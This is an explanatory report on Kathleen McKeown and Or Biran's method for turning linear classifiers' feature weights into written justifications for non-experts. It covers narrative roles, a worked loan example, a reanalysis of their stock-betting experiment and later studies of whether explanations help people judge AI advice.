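# Kathleen McKeown and Or Biran on justifying machine learning predictions to non-experts

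## What Biran and McKeown set out to do

Kathleen McKeown and Or Biran are computer scientists who developed a method for explaining, in short written English, the evidence behind a machine learning system's prediction. They published this work between 2014 and 2017. The explanations were meant for people who have no training in machine learning but must decide whether to act on a prediction, such as a doctor considering a computer's diagnosis. McKeown and Biran argued that these people need reasons to accept or reject the prediction more than they need to know how the system works.

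Biran and McKeown both came to the problem from natural language generation (NLG), the automatic production of readable text. According to her curriculum vitae, McKeown has taught at Columbia University since 1982 and was founding director of its Data Science Institute from 2012 to 2018. Biran was her doctoral student, and on his Columbia web page he describes part of his doctoral work as "generating natural language justifications for the decisions of machine learning systems".

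Their first paper on the subject, *Justification Narratives for Individual Classifications*, appeared at a 2014 workshop on automated machine learning (AutoML) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They proposed sorting the evidence for a prediction under a small set of labels called "narrative roles". In *Visualizations For Justifying Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of student slides from the University of British Columbia, Johnson asked what non-experts, the intended audience, would make of labels in the paper's figure such as "Y-Prior" and "Slope". In his thesis, *Data-Driven Solutions to Bottlenecks in Natural Language Generation*, defended in 2016, Biran (2017) built the 2014 scheme into a larger text generator, tested the result on people who had to bet on stocks, and released the software as a package called PreJu. Biran and McKeown (2017) then described the method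 and the experiment in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, a seven-page paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

Most of Biran's thesis is about how a text generator can learn the facts, phrasing and usual order of presentation of a new subject without a programmer's help. Justifying predictions was one of three applications, alongside biographies and descriptions of companies. He treated a prediction much like the facts of a person's life, as data from which a program must select, arrange and word the parts worth reading.

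### Classifiers, features and weights

The predictions come from classifiers, which are programs that assign a case to one of several classes using rules learned from data. In a spam filter, for example, each case is an email, and the classes are "spam" and "not spam". The filter uses features, which are measured properties of a case. One feature might be 1 if the email contains the words "bank account" and 0 if it does not.

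Biran and McKeown concentrated on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and add up the results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a filter has learned a weight of 3 for "Nigerian prince", 2 for "bank account" and −4 for "joke", and that it labels a message spam when the total is above zero. A message with the first two phrases scores 3 + 2 = 5. If the word "joke" also occurs in it, the score falls to 1, and the filter still labels it spam, though only just. With more than two classes, the classifier computes one such sum for each class *y*,

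$$f(y, x) = \sum_i \theta_{yi}\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of feature *i* and $\theta_{yi}$ its weight for that class, and it predicts the class with the highest sum. Several of the most common methods in machine learning have this form, logistic regression among them.

### The case against the white box

The argument starts from an older kind of program, the rule-based expert system, which draws its conclusions from rules that people wrote down. McKeown had built one in the 1980s called ADVISOR, which answered students' questions about which courses to take. One of its rules, as given in McKeown and Weida (1988), *Highlighting User Related Advice*, was that a student cannot take a course before its prerequisite. A student whose request fails on that rule can read the rule and check her own record to see whether the advice is sound. In this case, an explanation of how the program reached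 its answer also gives her a reason to accept it. A system that shows its workings in this way is usually called a "white box", or a "glass box" in Biran's thesis, while a "black box" gives only the answer.

Biran and McKeown argued that experts in a field may not understand a statistical model used in it. A cardiologist, for example, may know a great deal about hearts but not know how to interpret a table of learned weights. They thought it unreasonable to expect such a person to understand the model "regardless of how transparently it is presented", and concluded that the white box was no longer useful to most users. Biran allowed one notable exception, the shallow decision tree, a short series of questions that anyone can follow. But Biran and McKeown thought a black box with no justification was "even worse", since it gives the user no basis for judging its predictions.

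Biran calls the alternative a "self-explaining box". Along with its prediction, the system supplies a few plain sentences that are, in the words of the 2017 paper, "not about the model, but about the evidence that led to the prediction". In one of Biran's examples, a classifier helps a doctor assess a patient. Its text would name influenza as the likely condition and give mild fever, sore throat and nausea as the main evidence. It would add that a cough and an upset stomach, both expected with influenza, are missing, and that a mild skin rash counts against the diagnosis. The doctor can follow this explanation without knowing any of the model's weights. A doctor who knows that the patient has had the rash for years can also discount it, which the classifier could not do.

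Biran and McKeown offered justifications rather than explanations. In this report, an explanation is an account of how the model reached its prediction, and a justification is an account of the evidence that lets a person judge whether to accept it. Biran noted that researchers often used the words interchangeably, and the distinction was later disputed. He drew it most sharply when discussing a 2007 survey by Tintarev and Masthoff, which listed seven benefits of explanation in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. He wrote that any kind of justification provides four of them (trust, persuasiveness, and helping users decide better and faster), but that only explanation provides transparency and lets users point out the system's errors. By his own account, then, his approach was not designed to deliver those last two benefits.

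The premise about what non-experts can understand is plausible, but Biran and McKeown relied on earlier research to support it and did not test it themselves. Their experiment compared justifications with a bare prediction, and no participant saw the full model.

### What they built on

The problem first arose with expert systems. By 1975, developers of MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system, were discussing the need to explain its decisions. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues describe the goal of that first generation as putting a system's internal goals and strategies into words. This soon proved insufficient. By Biran's account, XPLAIN, which William Swartout described in 1983, was among the first frameworks to stress that an explanation should contain justifications as well as a trace of the steps. In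 1995 Ye and Johnson compared three kinds of explanation for an expert system's advice and found that justifications in particular made users more willing to accept it. The demand for justification is therefore older than the statistical models that Biran and McKeown blamed for it, and white-box expert systems had served users less well than the pair's contrast implies.

McKeown's own research in the 1980s had a similar aim. *Tailoring Explanations for the User* (McKeown, Wish and Matthews, 1985) describes how ADVISOR should vary its reasons with the student's purpose. Asked whether to take discrete mathematics and data structures this semester, the system might answer yes to every student but give different reasons. It would tell a student anxious to finish the requirements that later courses depend on these two, and a student interested in artificial intelligence that taking them would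 allow the introductory AI course next semester. The system was to infer the purpose from the student's earlier questions, and to give a neutral reason when the inference was weak. Much of this was still unfinished in 1985, but Weida and McKeown report that by the spring of 1987 students in a graduate course at Columbia were trying the system out.

Three years later McKeown and Weida argued that explanations also improve when the program leaves things out. ADVISOR's raw record of its reasoning ran to dozens of lines. The text generator cut steps that had no bearing on the student's goal, steps it had already mentioned, and steps too obvious to state, such as that the second semester of junior year is a semester. It also dropped anything its choice of verb already implied. They acknowledged that the result "doesn't provide the entire logical basis for a conclusion". A later system, COMET,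 gave instructions for maintaining military radios and adapted its wording to the user's vocabulary. *Tailoring Lexical Choice to the User's Vocabulary in Multimedia Explanation Generation* (McKeown, Robin and Tanenblatt, 1993) describes how, for a user who did not know the word "polarity", COMET could replace an instruction to check the polarity with one to line up the plus signs on the battery and its compartment.

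McKeown's work with Biran keeps the selection and plain wording of her earlier systems but does not tailor the text to individual readers. ADVISOR tracked what a particular student wanted, and COMET tracked which words a particular user knew. The 2017 method has no such model of its reader and treats non-experts as a single audience. Also, ADVISOR's reasons, even when heavily pruned, came from rules that a student could have read and understood, whereas the later method had to find reasons in a set of numbers.

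McKeown has had a lasting interest in explanation. Her curriculum vitae lists an October 2016 talk on "Making Expert Material Accessible to Non-Experts" and a co-authored 2024 paper on whether language models' explanations of themselves let people predict what the models will do. It also lists a project of about $2.1 million, running from March 2025 to February 2027, on "Characterizing, Explaining and Defending Against Risks in LLMs" (large language models). These entries do not show whether she still holds the position of the 2017 paper, and Biran's later opinions are not evidence of hers.

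Marek Druzdzel had proposed using words in place of numbers in 1996, in his work on Bayesian networks, which are models that link causes and effects by probabilities. He thought probability theory a poor model of human reasoning. He suggested replacing ranges of probability with expressions such as "unlikely" or "very likely", and stating which way each piece of evidence pointed. For instance, a lower likelihood of excessive oil consumption is evidence against worn piston rings. Biran acknowledged that Druzdzel had tackled a similar problem, but objected that he used only ready-made text, relied on a hand-written knowledge base, did not distinguish the roles that evidence can play, and never evaluated the proposal. The last objection is awkward for Biran's own case, because he and McKeown cite Druzdzel, along with a survey of methods and one other source, as showing that users prefer verbal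 expressions to figures.

The third, a study of film recommendations by Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), is stronger evidence. The system recommended films based on ratings by people with similar tastes, the user's "neighbours", and the researchers measured how satisfied users were with different ways of justifying a recommendation. Simple and conclusive justifications did best, such as a summary of the neighbours' ratings or the presence of a favourite actor. Those that included the model's confidence or displayed the full graph of neighbours scored lower than no justification at all. This is good evidence that more detail about a model can leave users less satisfied than none, at least when they are choosing a film, where a mistake matters little. It doesn't show whether people make better decisions when they see less of the model. Later studies of recommender systems, including one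 by Bilgic and Mooney (2005), favoured justifications based on features over those based on neighbours or the user's own history, which also suited Biran and McKeown's plan.

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile worked out how to measure what each feature contributes to a single prediction. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) compared the classifier's prediction with the one it would have made without that feature's value. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. When a model is too complex to read directly, LIME fits a simpler one, usually linear, that behaves like it on cases close to the one being explained. For a complicated spam filter, it would produce a short list of weighted words that roughly reproduces the filter's behaviour on messages similar to the one in question, though the weights may not hold for other mail. This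 is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its prediction.

Biran did not cover LIME in his thesis's survey of related work, and he left neural networks and other complex models to future research. In their 2017 paper, Biran and McKeown included LIME and called such work "complementary" to theirs. They pointed out that a model considered interpretable in this literature is interpretable to a statistician or a machine learning expert. Their method would take the weights of LIME's simple model and turn them into sentences for non-experts. For complex models, this adds a possible source of error, since the text can be no more accurate than the simple model's approximation.

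Much of their aim rested on ideas already current by 2017: that advice needs to be justified as well as traced to how it was reached, that words may serve lay readers better than figures, and that one can isolate each feature's contribution to a prediction. They added a general procedure for turning those contributions into readable prose without a hand-written knowledge base for each new subject. They also claimed to be the first to account for missing evidence, like the absent cough in the influenza example. A list of the features that contributed most to a prediction leaves out such evidence because it contributed little or nothing in that case.

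## Turning a classifier's numbers into a written justification

Biran and McKeown's method computes two numbers for each feature, its contribution to this prediction and its usual contribution to predictions of the same class. The program needs the second number to report that expected evidence is missing. Comparing the two determines the feature's narrative role, and a text generator turns the roles into sentences. The definitions below come from section 7.2 of Biran's thesis, which restates parts of the 2014 workshop paper. Johnson, who rebuilt the calculation as a student project, credits the 2014 paper with the same two formulas, so this part of the method seems to have changed little after 2014.

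### Effect, importance and roles

A feature's *effect* is its contribution to the prediction at hand, which is its weight for the predicted class times its value in this case:

$$\text{Effect}_{yi} = \theta_{yi}\, x_i$$

Its *importance* is the effect one would expect in that class. Biran and McKeown estimate it by replacing the case's own value with the class average:

$$\text{Importance}_{yi} = \theta_{yi}\, \frac{\sum_{x \in X_y} x_i}{|X_y|}$$

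$X_y$ is the set of training cases in class *y*. In a classifier that predicts whether applicants will repay loans, income has the same importance for everyone in the "will repay" class, but its effect depends on how much each applicant earns.

The method then classes each feature's importance and effect as high or low. It ranks the features with positive importance and takes them from the top until they account for at least 75% of the total. Those features count as high importance and the rest as low. It does the same for the features with negative importance. The cut-off for effects lies halfway between the smallest high importance and the largest low one. The 75% threshold is adjustable. Biran and McKeown chose it for their experiments, and they note that the rule works best when importance is unevenly spread. If ten features were equally important, eight of them would count as high, and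 the choice of which two to leave out would be arbitrary.

Combining the two scales gives eight roles, plus "negligible" for features that are low on both.

| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High positive importance** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Low importance** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
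| **High negative importance** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Normal evidence supports the prediction as it usually does for that class. Exceptional evidence comes from a feature that rarely matters much but has a surprisingly high value in this case. A reader might distrust a prediction that depends on such a value, or might recognise it as rare but solid evidence. Contrarian evidence supports the prediction although the feature usually counts against that class. This can happen only with features that take negative values, such as a stock's recent return.

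Biran and McKeown also include counter-evidence roles, which mirror these three, because a person may give evidence against the prediction more weight than the classifier does.

Missing evidence comes from a feature that usually counts strongly for the class but contributed little to this prediction. Biran points out that, depending on the field, this may suggest that the prediction is wrong, or that the other evidence is exceptionally sound, since it was enough by itself. The method leaves that judgement to the reader. Missing counter-evidence comes from a feature that usually counts against the class but hardly does so this time.

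### A loan application

Suppose that a classifier predicts that an applicant will repay a loan. All the figures here are invented, and the units don't matter.

| Feature | Weight | Class average | Applicant's value | Importance | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Normal evidence |
| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Missing evidence |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | Exceptional evidence |
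| Debt | −1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 | Normal counter-evidence |
| Late payments | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | Negligible |

The positive importances add up to 5.3. Income makes up 57% of that, and income and years in job together make up 94%, so these two have high importance and savings has low importance. The cut-off for positive effects is 1.15, halfway between 2.0 and 0.3. Income and savings exceed it, but years in job does not. On the negative side, debt accounts for 94% of the total, and the cut-off is −0.8, which debt passes but late payments do not. The effects add up to 3.45, so the classifier predicts repayment, as it does for any total above zero.

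With the templates in Biran's thesis, the justification could read:

> The loan classifier predicts that the applicant will repay. The main evidence is income, which is strong evidence here, as it normally is. Savings provide unusually strong evidence. Years in job would normally provide strong evidence, but they do not in this case. Debt is strong evidence against the prediction, as it normally is.

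A loan officer learns from this that the applicant has just started the job, or at least that something about the job is unusual. A ranking by effect would put years in job fourth out of five.

The wording has some faults, however. "Income, which is normal" could mean that the applicant earns an average amount, and "missing" could mean that the applicant left a box on the form empty. The templates name each feature but don't show its value or whether that value is high or low. Most readers can guess this for income, but someone new to investing may not know whether a high price/earnings ratio is a good sign. Readers also can't tell how much the prediction depends on any one item. If this applicant had only average savings, the total would drop to 1.75 but the prediction would be the same, which would matter to someone who doubted the savings figure.

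### From roles to sentences

The generator first chooses which features to mention. By default it includes every feature that isn't negligible, but Biran describes other strategies. A music service might give only the two strongest points in favour, such as that a band plays heavy metal and comes from New York. A system for doctors might take the top few features from each group of roles, ranking evidence and counter-evidence by effect and missing evidence by importance. For the loan, the music service's strategy would include income and savings but leave out the debt and the new job. Johnson's version highlighted only features with high effect and high importance. In the loan example those are income and debt, so the missing evidence would again be left out.

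Each chosen feature produces one message about its role. The thesis adds two messages that give the prediction and its main evidence, which is why income appears twice in the loan text. The thesis has two to four templates for each role. The later *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* has five, including the clearer phrase "typical evidence in support of the prediction".

The generator can also add sentences from Wikipedia to explain what a feature is and why it might matter. The program searches Wikipedia once for each classifier to find short sentences whose subject is the feature's name. It rejects any with more than one other proper noun, since these tend to need context. When writing a justification, it prefers sentences about features that the other messages mention and sentences that share a theme. Each added sentence carries a penalty, which keeps their number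 small.

This only works if the feature has a name that people use. One of the strongest features in Johnson's demonstration was "EmbarkedC", which no encyclopedia defines. The definitions are also general and have no connection to the learned weights. If a classifier had learned to treat a high dividend as a bad sign, the justification could list the dividend as counter-evidence next to a sentence that describes dividends as good.

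Biran and McKeown ordered the messages with a statistical model of discourse they had published in 2015. It gives the probability that one kind of link between statements will follow another. Two messages on the same side of the argument can have an "expansion" link, where the second adds to the first. Messages on opposite sides can have a "comparison" link, where the second contrasts with the first. The prediction comes first, and the program then picks each following message at random according to the model's probabilities, with a preference for keeping messages about the same feature together.

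Missing evidence is grouped with counter-evidence for this purpose. A sentence about the applicant's new job can therefore follow one about savings and open with a contrasting connective, which suggests that the new job is a reason for doubt. This fits poorly with Biran's remark that missing evidence can also be a sign of strength.

Finally, the program chooses templates for the wording, guided by a language model built from Wikipedia that estimates how likely one phrase is to follow another across sentences. Half the time, it puts no connective between linked messages. Otherwise it picks one from a short list, and each use of a connective halves the chance that it will appear again. Because several of these steps involve chance, two people with identical applications could receive justifications with different wording and order.

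Programmers can call PreJu, Biran's Java package, from their own code, with built-in support for logistic regression and a support vector machine, two classifiers from the machine learning toolkit Weka. They can also run it by itself with almost any classifier by supplying each feature's effect and importance in an XML file, but the generated text then depends on scores the programmer calculated elsewhere. To adapt PreJu to a new subject, the programmer provides training data and a collection of texts in the field, and can choose a selection strategy or write a new one.

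### When the roles mislead

Biran and McKeown concede that their method can miss important evidence when features are highly correlated, because the classifier may divide the weight among them. Suppose the bank in the loan example records savings twice, under two names, and the classifier gives each copy a weight of 0.25 instead of giving one a weight of 0.5. The applicant's total is still 3.45, but each copy has an importance of 0.15 and an effect of 1.0, which is below the cut-off of 1.075 for positive effects. Both copies are negligible, so the text omits the second-largest contribution to the prediction.

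Their own stock classifier was open to this problem because its features included a share's momentum over 2, 5, 10 and 30 days. They suggested grouping correlated features, which in the loan example would restore the savings message. They also mentioned principal components analysis, which replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures of them. They thought this would suit the classifier better but be harder to interpret. Such a mixture seems hard to name in a sentence for non-experts.

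Biran and McKeown's formulas also make a feature's role depend on where its scale starts, a problem they do not mention. Suppose the bank credits everyone with two extra years in their job. With a weight of 1, this adds 2 to every applicant's total. Lowering the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every total, by 2 cancels the change, so every applicant's score stays the same. However, years in job now has an importance of 4.0 and an effect of 2.1, and the cut-off has moved to 1.65. The feature has therefore changed from missing evidence to normal evidence, although the person and the prediction are the same.

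The shift can also affect other features. If the applicant's savings had been 3 instead of 4, their effect would have been 1.5, which is above the old cut-off and below the new one. Savings would then have changed from exceptional evidence to negligible because the bank had changed how it counted years of employment. Changing the unit would not cause this, because if the bank counted months instead of years, the weight would shrink by the same factor as the values grew.

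Other ways of explaining predictions have a similar weakness. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) studied methods that indicate which parts of an input mattered to a neural network. They added a constant to the input data in a way that did not affect the model, and found that many of the methods then gave misleading results. They proposed that any reliable method should pass this test.

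One remedy for the loan classifier is to subtract each feature's average over all applicants from its value, so that zero means "average". Importance would then measure how people who repay differ from applicants in general, which is closer to what a reader would take "normally" to mean. The formulas do not require this step, and a user of PreJu could easily overlook it.

### Weight of evidence

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, also wanted to present predictions in terms of evidence for and against, but started from probabilities instead of learned weights. They used a quantity called the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence *e* is if a hypothesis *h* is true with how likely it is if *h* is false:

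$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \bar{h})}$$

If a fever is twice as likely in people with influenza as in people without it, its weight of evidence for influenza is log 2, or about 0.7. A positive weight is evidence for the hypothesis, and a negative weight is evidence against it. The measure separates the evidence from the base rate, which is how common influenza was before the fever was considered.

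Changing where a scale starts does not affect this ratio, because the same people still have the same symptoms or the same years of employment. Weight of evidence also handles absences differently. Suppose that 80% of influenza patients cough and 20% of other patients do (again, invented figures). The absence of a cough then has a weight of log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, which counts as evidence against influenza. In Biran and McKeown's method, a cough recorded as 1 or 0 has zero effect when it is absent, so the method detects the absence only by comparing that effect with the cough's importance. Their method therefore needs a "missing evidence" role partly because of how it measures effect.

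The two methods agree in one case. An appendix to *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* shows that in logistic regression a feature's weight of evidence can equal its weight times its value, which is Biran and McKeown's effect. This requires that the features do not interact and that the intercept matches the base rate. The second condition determines where zero should be, because a value of zero must then leave the odds unchanged. Adding two years to everyone's recorded time in their job changes the intercept but not the proportion of people who repay, so at most one version of the loan classifier can meet the second condition.

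Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also argued that an explanation should show why the model chose one answer over another. Biran and McKeown's formulas use only the weights for the predicted class, which can mislead when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model predicts influenza, and fever has a weight of 2 for influenza and 3 for pneumonia. The formulas count fever as evidence for influenza even though it narrows influenza's lead over pneumonia. Weight of evidence can compare the two diseases directly. When there are many possible answers, the method rules them out in stages. For example, it can first show why a viral disease is more likely than a bacterial one, and then why influenza is more likely than other viral diseases.

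However, the method needs the probability of each feature's value given the class and the features already counted, which many classifiers don't compute. Someone must then estimate it from the model's predictions, which is hard for data such as images. The order in which the method takes the features can also change the results: the first of two near-identical features would receive almost all the weight and the second almost none. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow for grouping related features, as Biran and McKeown had suggested. Their output is a bar chart, which they tried out on machine learning practitioners. It has no equivalent of "exceptional" evidence, so the narrative roles are still more useful for telling a lay reader that something is unusual.

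Biran and McKeown's method needs a linear model. For a neural network, LIME's simple linear model can supply the effects. Importance is harder to obtain because it depends on the average member of the class, who may be very different from the person being classified, and the linear model's weights may not hold for someone so different. A safer approach is to average a feature's effect over many predictions, which *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* mentions in passing. With LIME, that would mean fitting a separate linear model for each prediction.

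## Testing whether justifications help people judge predictions

Biran and McKeown tested their method by asking people to bet on the stock market, to see whether justifications help readers tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Researchers often call this aim "appropriate reliance", which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A justification that only makes people more willing to follow advice does not achieve this, because they will also follow wrong advice.

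### The stock experiment

The classifier was a logistic regression that predicted whether a company's share price would be higher or lower after ten business days. It used 23 features, including recent highs, momentum, past returns and valuation measures such as the price/earnings ratio. Biran and McKeown trained it on two years of daily prices for the large American companies in the S&P 500. When they tested it on the day after the training period, it was right 58.5% of the time.

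For the experiment, the classifier predicted on 7 July 2016 how the stock prices of 487 of these companies would change by 21 July. Biran and McKeown then recruited 33 people with no special experience of investing or machine learning through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks. They saw a prediction about a stock, without the company's name, and chose whether to buy the stock. They also said whether the information had helped them and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5. To make participants behave like investors, Biran and McKeown offered relatively large bonuses to the two who made the most virtual money.

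The participants answered 1,948 questions, enough to cover every stock once in each of four conditions: the prediction alone, with a graphic of the key features' effects, with a written justification, and with both. The graphic closely resembled the one in the paper that introduced LIME. Biran notes in his thesis that it used the narrative roles to pick out the key features, so it was not a fully independent alternative to the text.

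| | Prediction only | Graphic | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct choices) | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.10% | 32.17% |
| Precision (bought stocks that rose) | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Recall (rising stocks that participants bought) | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Financial return | 1.71% | 2.10% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
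| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Every kind of justification improved on the prediction alone, and text combined with a graphic had the best accuracy. Biran and McKeown reported that the differences in the accuracy measures were statistically significant, except between text and graphic and between text and the combination. For helpfulness and satisfaction, only the difference between text and graphic was not significant. They concluded that adding text to a graphic was worthwhile, though they could not show that text was better than a graphic.

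McKeown and Biran's main evidence that justifications improved people's judgement was that people became more accurate while agreeing with the classifier less. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, they took this as a sign that the justifications gave people enough information to decide, in some cases, that the classifier was wrong.

### Rechecking the results

An accuracy of 24% to 32% is strange for a choice between two options, since random guessing would be right about half the time. Biran and McKeown commented on the low recall, suggesting that participants had behaved like "fearful investors", but did not discuss the low accuracy. Their published scores are enough to work out what happened. The calculations below are not theirs and treat "avoid" as a prediction that the stock will fall.

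In all four columns, accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with one another only if 79% of the stocks rose. They exactly match a set of 457 stocks, of which 361 rose. (Biran and McKeown don't explain why the scores would leave out 30 of the 487 stocks.) News reports also point to a rising market. The S&P 500 gained 3.2% in two weeks, from a close of 2,097.90 on 7 July, according to Sharecast's *US close* (2016), to 2,165.17 on 21 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks close lower, breaking record-setting win streak* (2016).

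A person who bought every stock would therefore have scored 79%. The participants scored much lower because they bought so few.

| | Prediction only | Graphic | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought, out of 457 | 99 | 133 | 127 | 141 |
| Share bought | 22% | 29% | 28% | 31% |
| Bought stocks that rose | 56 | 84 | 82 | 96 |

With both text and graphic, participants bought 42 more stocks than with the prediction alone, and their accuracy was 8.3 percentage points higher. If participants had picked those 42 stocks at random and 79% had risen, the extra purchases would have added 5.3 points, and better choices would account for the other 3.0. But if the extra stocks had risen only 57% of the time, like those bought on the prediction alone, buying more would explain just 1.2 points.

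The proportion of bought stocks that rose went from 57% to 68%, which is some sign of better choices. But according to a standard test for comparing two proportions, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Even 68% is lower than the 79% expected from picking stocks at random. Participants' returns of 1.7% to 2.8% were also below the index's 3.2%, though this comparison is rough because the index gives larger companies more weight.

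The participants probably did badly because they followed a classifier that was often wrong. In the prediction-only condition, they agreed with it 85% of the time and were right 24% of the time. The classifier could only be right when a participant agreed with it and was right (at most 24% of cases) or disagreed with it and was wrong (at most 15%). So it was right at most 39% of the time, or 40% after allowing for the 30 missing stocks, far below the 58.5% in its own test.

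The agreement figures also conflict with Biran and McKeown's statement that the classifier predicted slightly more rises than falls. If the classifier predicted a rise for half the stocks and participants bought only 22% of them, they must have disagreed on at least 28%, but the table shows 15%. Either one of these figures is wrong or Biran and McKeown measured agreement in a way they did not describe.

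### What is left of the claim

The agreement figures, if correct, partly support Biran and McKeown's reading. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw both text and graphic disagreed with the classifier about 4 percentage points more often and were right about 8 points more often. For every hundred stocks, they must therefore have rejected about 6 more wrong predictions and about 2 fewer right ones. Their reliance on the classifier was more appropriate, although they still accepted at least two-thirds of its wrong predictions.

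However, people who had only become more willing to buy could have produced much the same pattern. Most of the classifier's mistakes in those two weeks were predictions that a stock would fall when it actually rose. People readier to buy would have overruled many of these mistakes even if they couldn't recognise them. If 79% of the stocks had fallen instead, 42 extra random purchases would have lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. The experiment covered a single two-week period, so it can't separate better judgement from a greater willingness to buy.

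The statistical support is also weaker than Biran and McKeown reported. They did not name their significance test. In the same standard test, the difference in accuracy between the bare prediction and the combination is clearly significant, since chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 0.5% of the time. No other difference in accuracy reaches the usual 5% threshold, including the one between the graphic alone and the graphic with text, which was their evidence for the value of adding text. A test that compared answers about the same stock might find more significant differences. But all the answers came from 33 people, who gave about 59 each, and a test that allowed for these repeated answers might find fewer.

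The stock experiment also had no placebo, such as a text of the same length and style that gave no real information about the prediction. Without one, it is hard to know whether participants responded to the evidence in the text or just to having a text. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) later used a "placebo explanation" as a control in a large experiment on common assumptions about interpretability. A suitable placebo for the stock experiment would have been a justification that assigned the narrative roles at random. If people had bought just as many stocks after reading it, the roles could not have explained their purchases.

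The experiment gives fairly good evidence that non-experts liked the justifications and found them helpful, and that those who saw both text and graphic made better bets in that fortnight. It gives weak evidence that the justifications helped them judge whether a prediction was correct.

### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

Later researchers designed experiments that could separate these possibilities. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them agree with it more often would raise their scores. In one study, people detected fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone detected them 87% of the time, so people would have done better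 to leave the decision to it.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest saw these plus an explanation. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every answer whether it was correct.

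For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. LIME selected them in some conditions, and a researcher selected them in others. The LSAT explanations were closer to Biran and McKeown's justifications because they supported an answer with up to two sentences of plain English. People wrote them because the researchers found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones. An explanation could support only the AI's chosen answer or also give reasons for the runner-up, much as Biran and McKeown's texts include counter-evidence.

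On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant gain over showing only the recommendation and confidence. Explanations written by people did not do significantly better than those from LIME.

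The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and LSAT questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. The explanations persuaded people in both cases. On books, when the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 5% higher with explanations than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggested that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

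In a pilot study, giving arguments for both answers reduced this overreliance somewhat. Bansal and colleagues then explained both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to follow its uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Biran and McKeown's use of counter-evidence could have the same problem, since a reader may learn to doubt a prediction without learning the right answer.

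People also felt helped when their accuracy had not improved. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw the version that adjusted to the AI's confidence called its assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the recommendation and its confidence, although the two groups did about equally well. So the similar rise in the stock experiment, from 46% to 84%, is poor evidence that the justifications improved anyone's judgement.

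Biran and McKeown did not give the classifier's confidence in any of their four conditions. Their text indicated it a little, indirectly, because a long list of counter-evidence suggests a close decision. The experiment can't rule out that a simple percentage would have worked as well as the text.

### What the reader already knows

A justification can help someone reject a prediction only if that person has relevant information that the classifier lacks. A doctor, for instance, might know that one of a patient's symptoms is an old complaint. The people betting on stocks had no experience of investing and did not know which companies they were judging, so it is unclear what information they could have added.

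Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) made this point formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They assumed that the model already makes the best prediction it can from the case, and that the explanation comes only from the model. The explanation then adds no information about the true answer, so a person with no knowledge of the task can do no better than follow the prediction. They imagined an alien who knows no human language and is sorting articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of letters with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

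They also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with the help of a made-up model. One group saw the person's age and education. The other saw the same information labelled only "feature A" and "feature B", so they could not use what they knew about incomes. The group that saw only the generic labels agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that saw age and education.

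People who could use their own knowledge still took the explanations into account. Among the 70 who believed that education matters more than age and that both go with higher income, 91% of answers agreed with the model when its explanation fitted those beliefs, and 84% did when the same predictions came with explanations that did not fit. An explanation can therefore change how much people trust a prediction, but whether the change is for the better depends on whether their beliefs are true.

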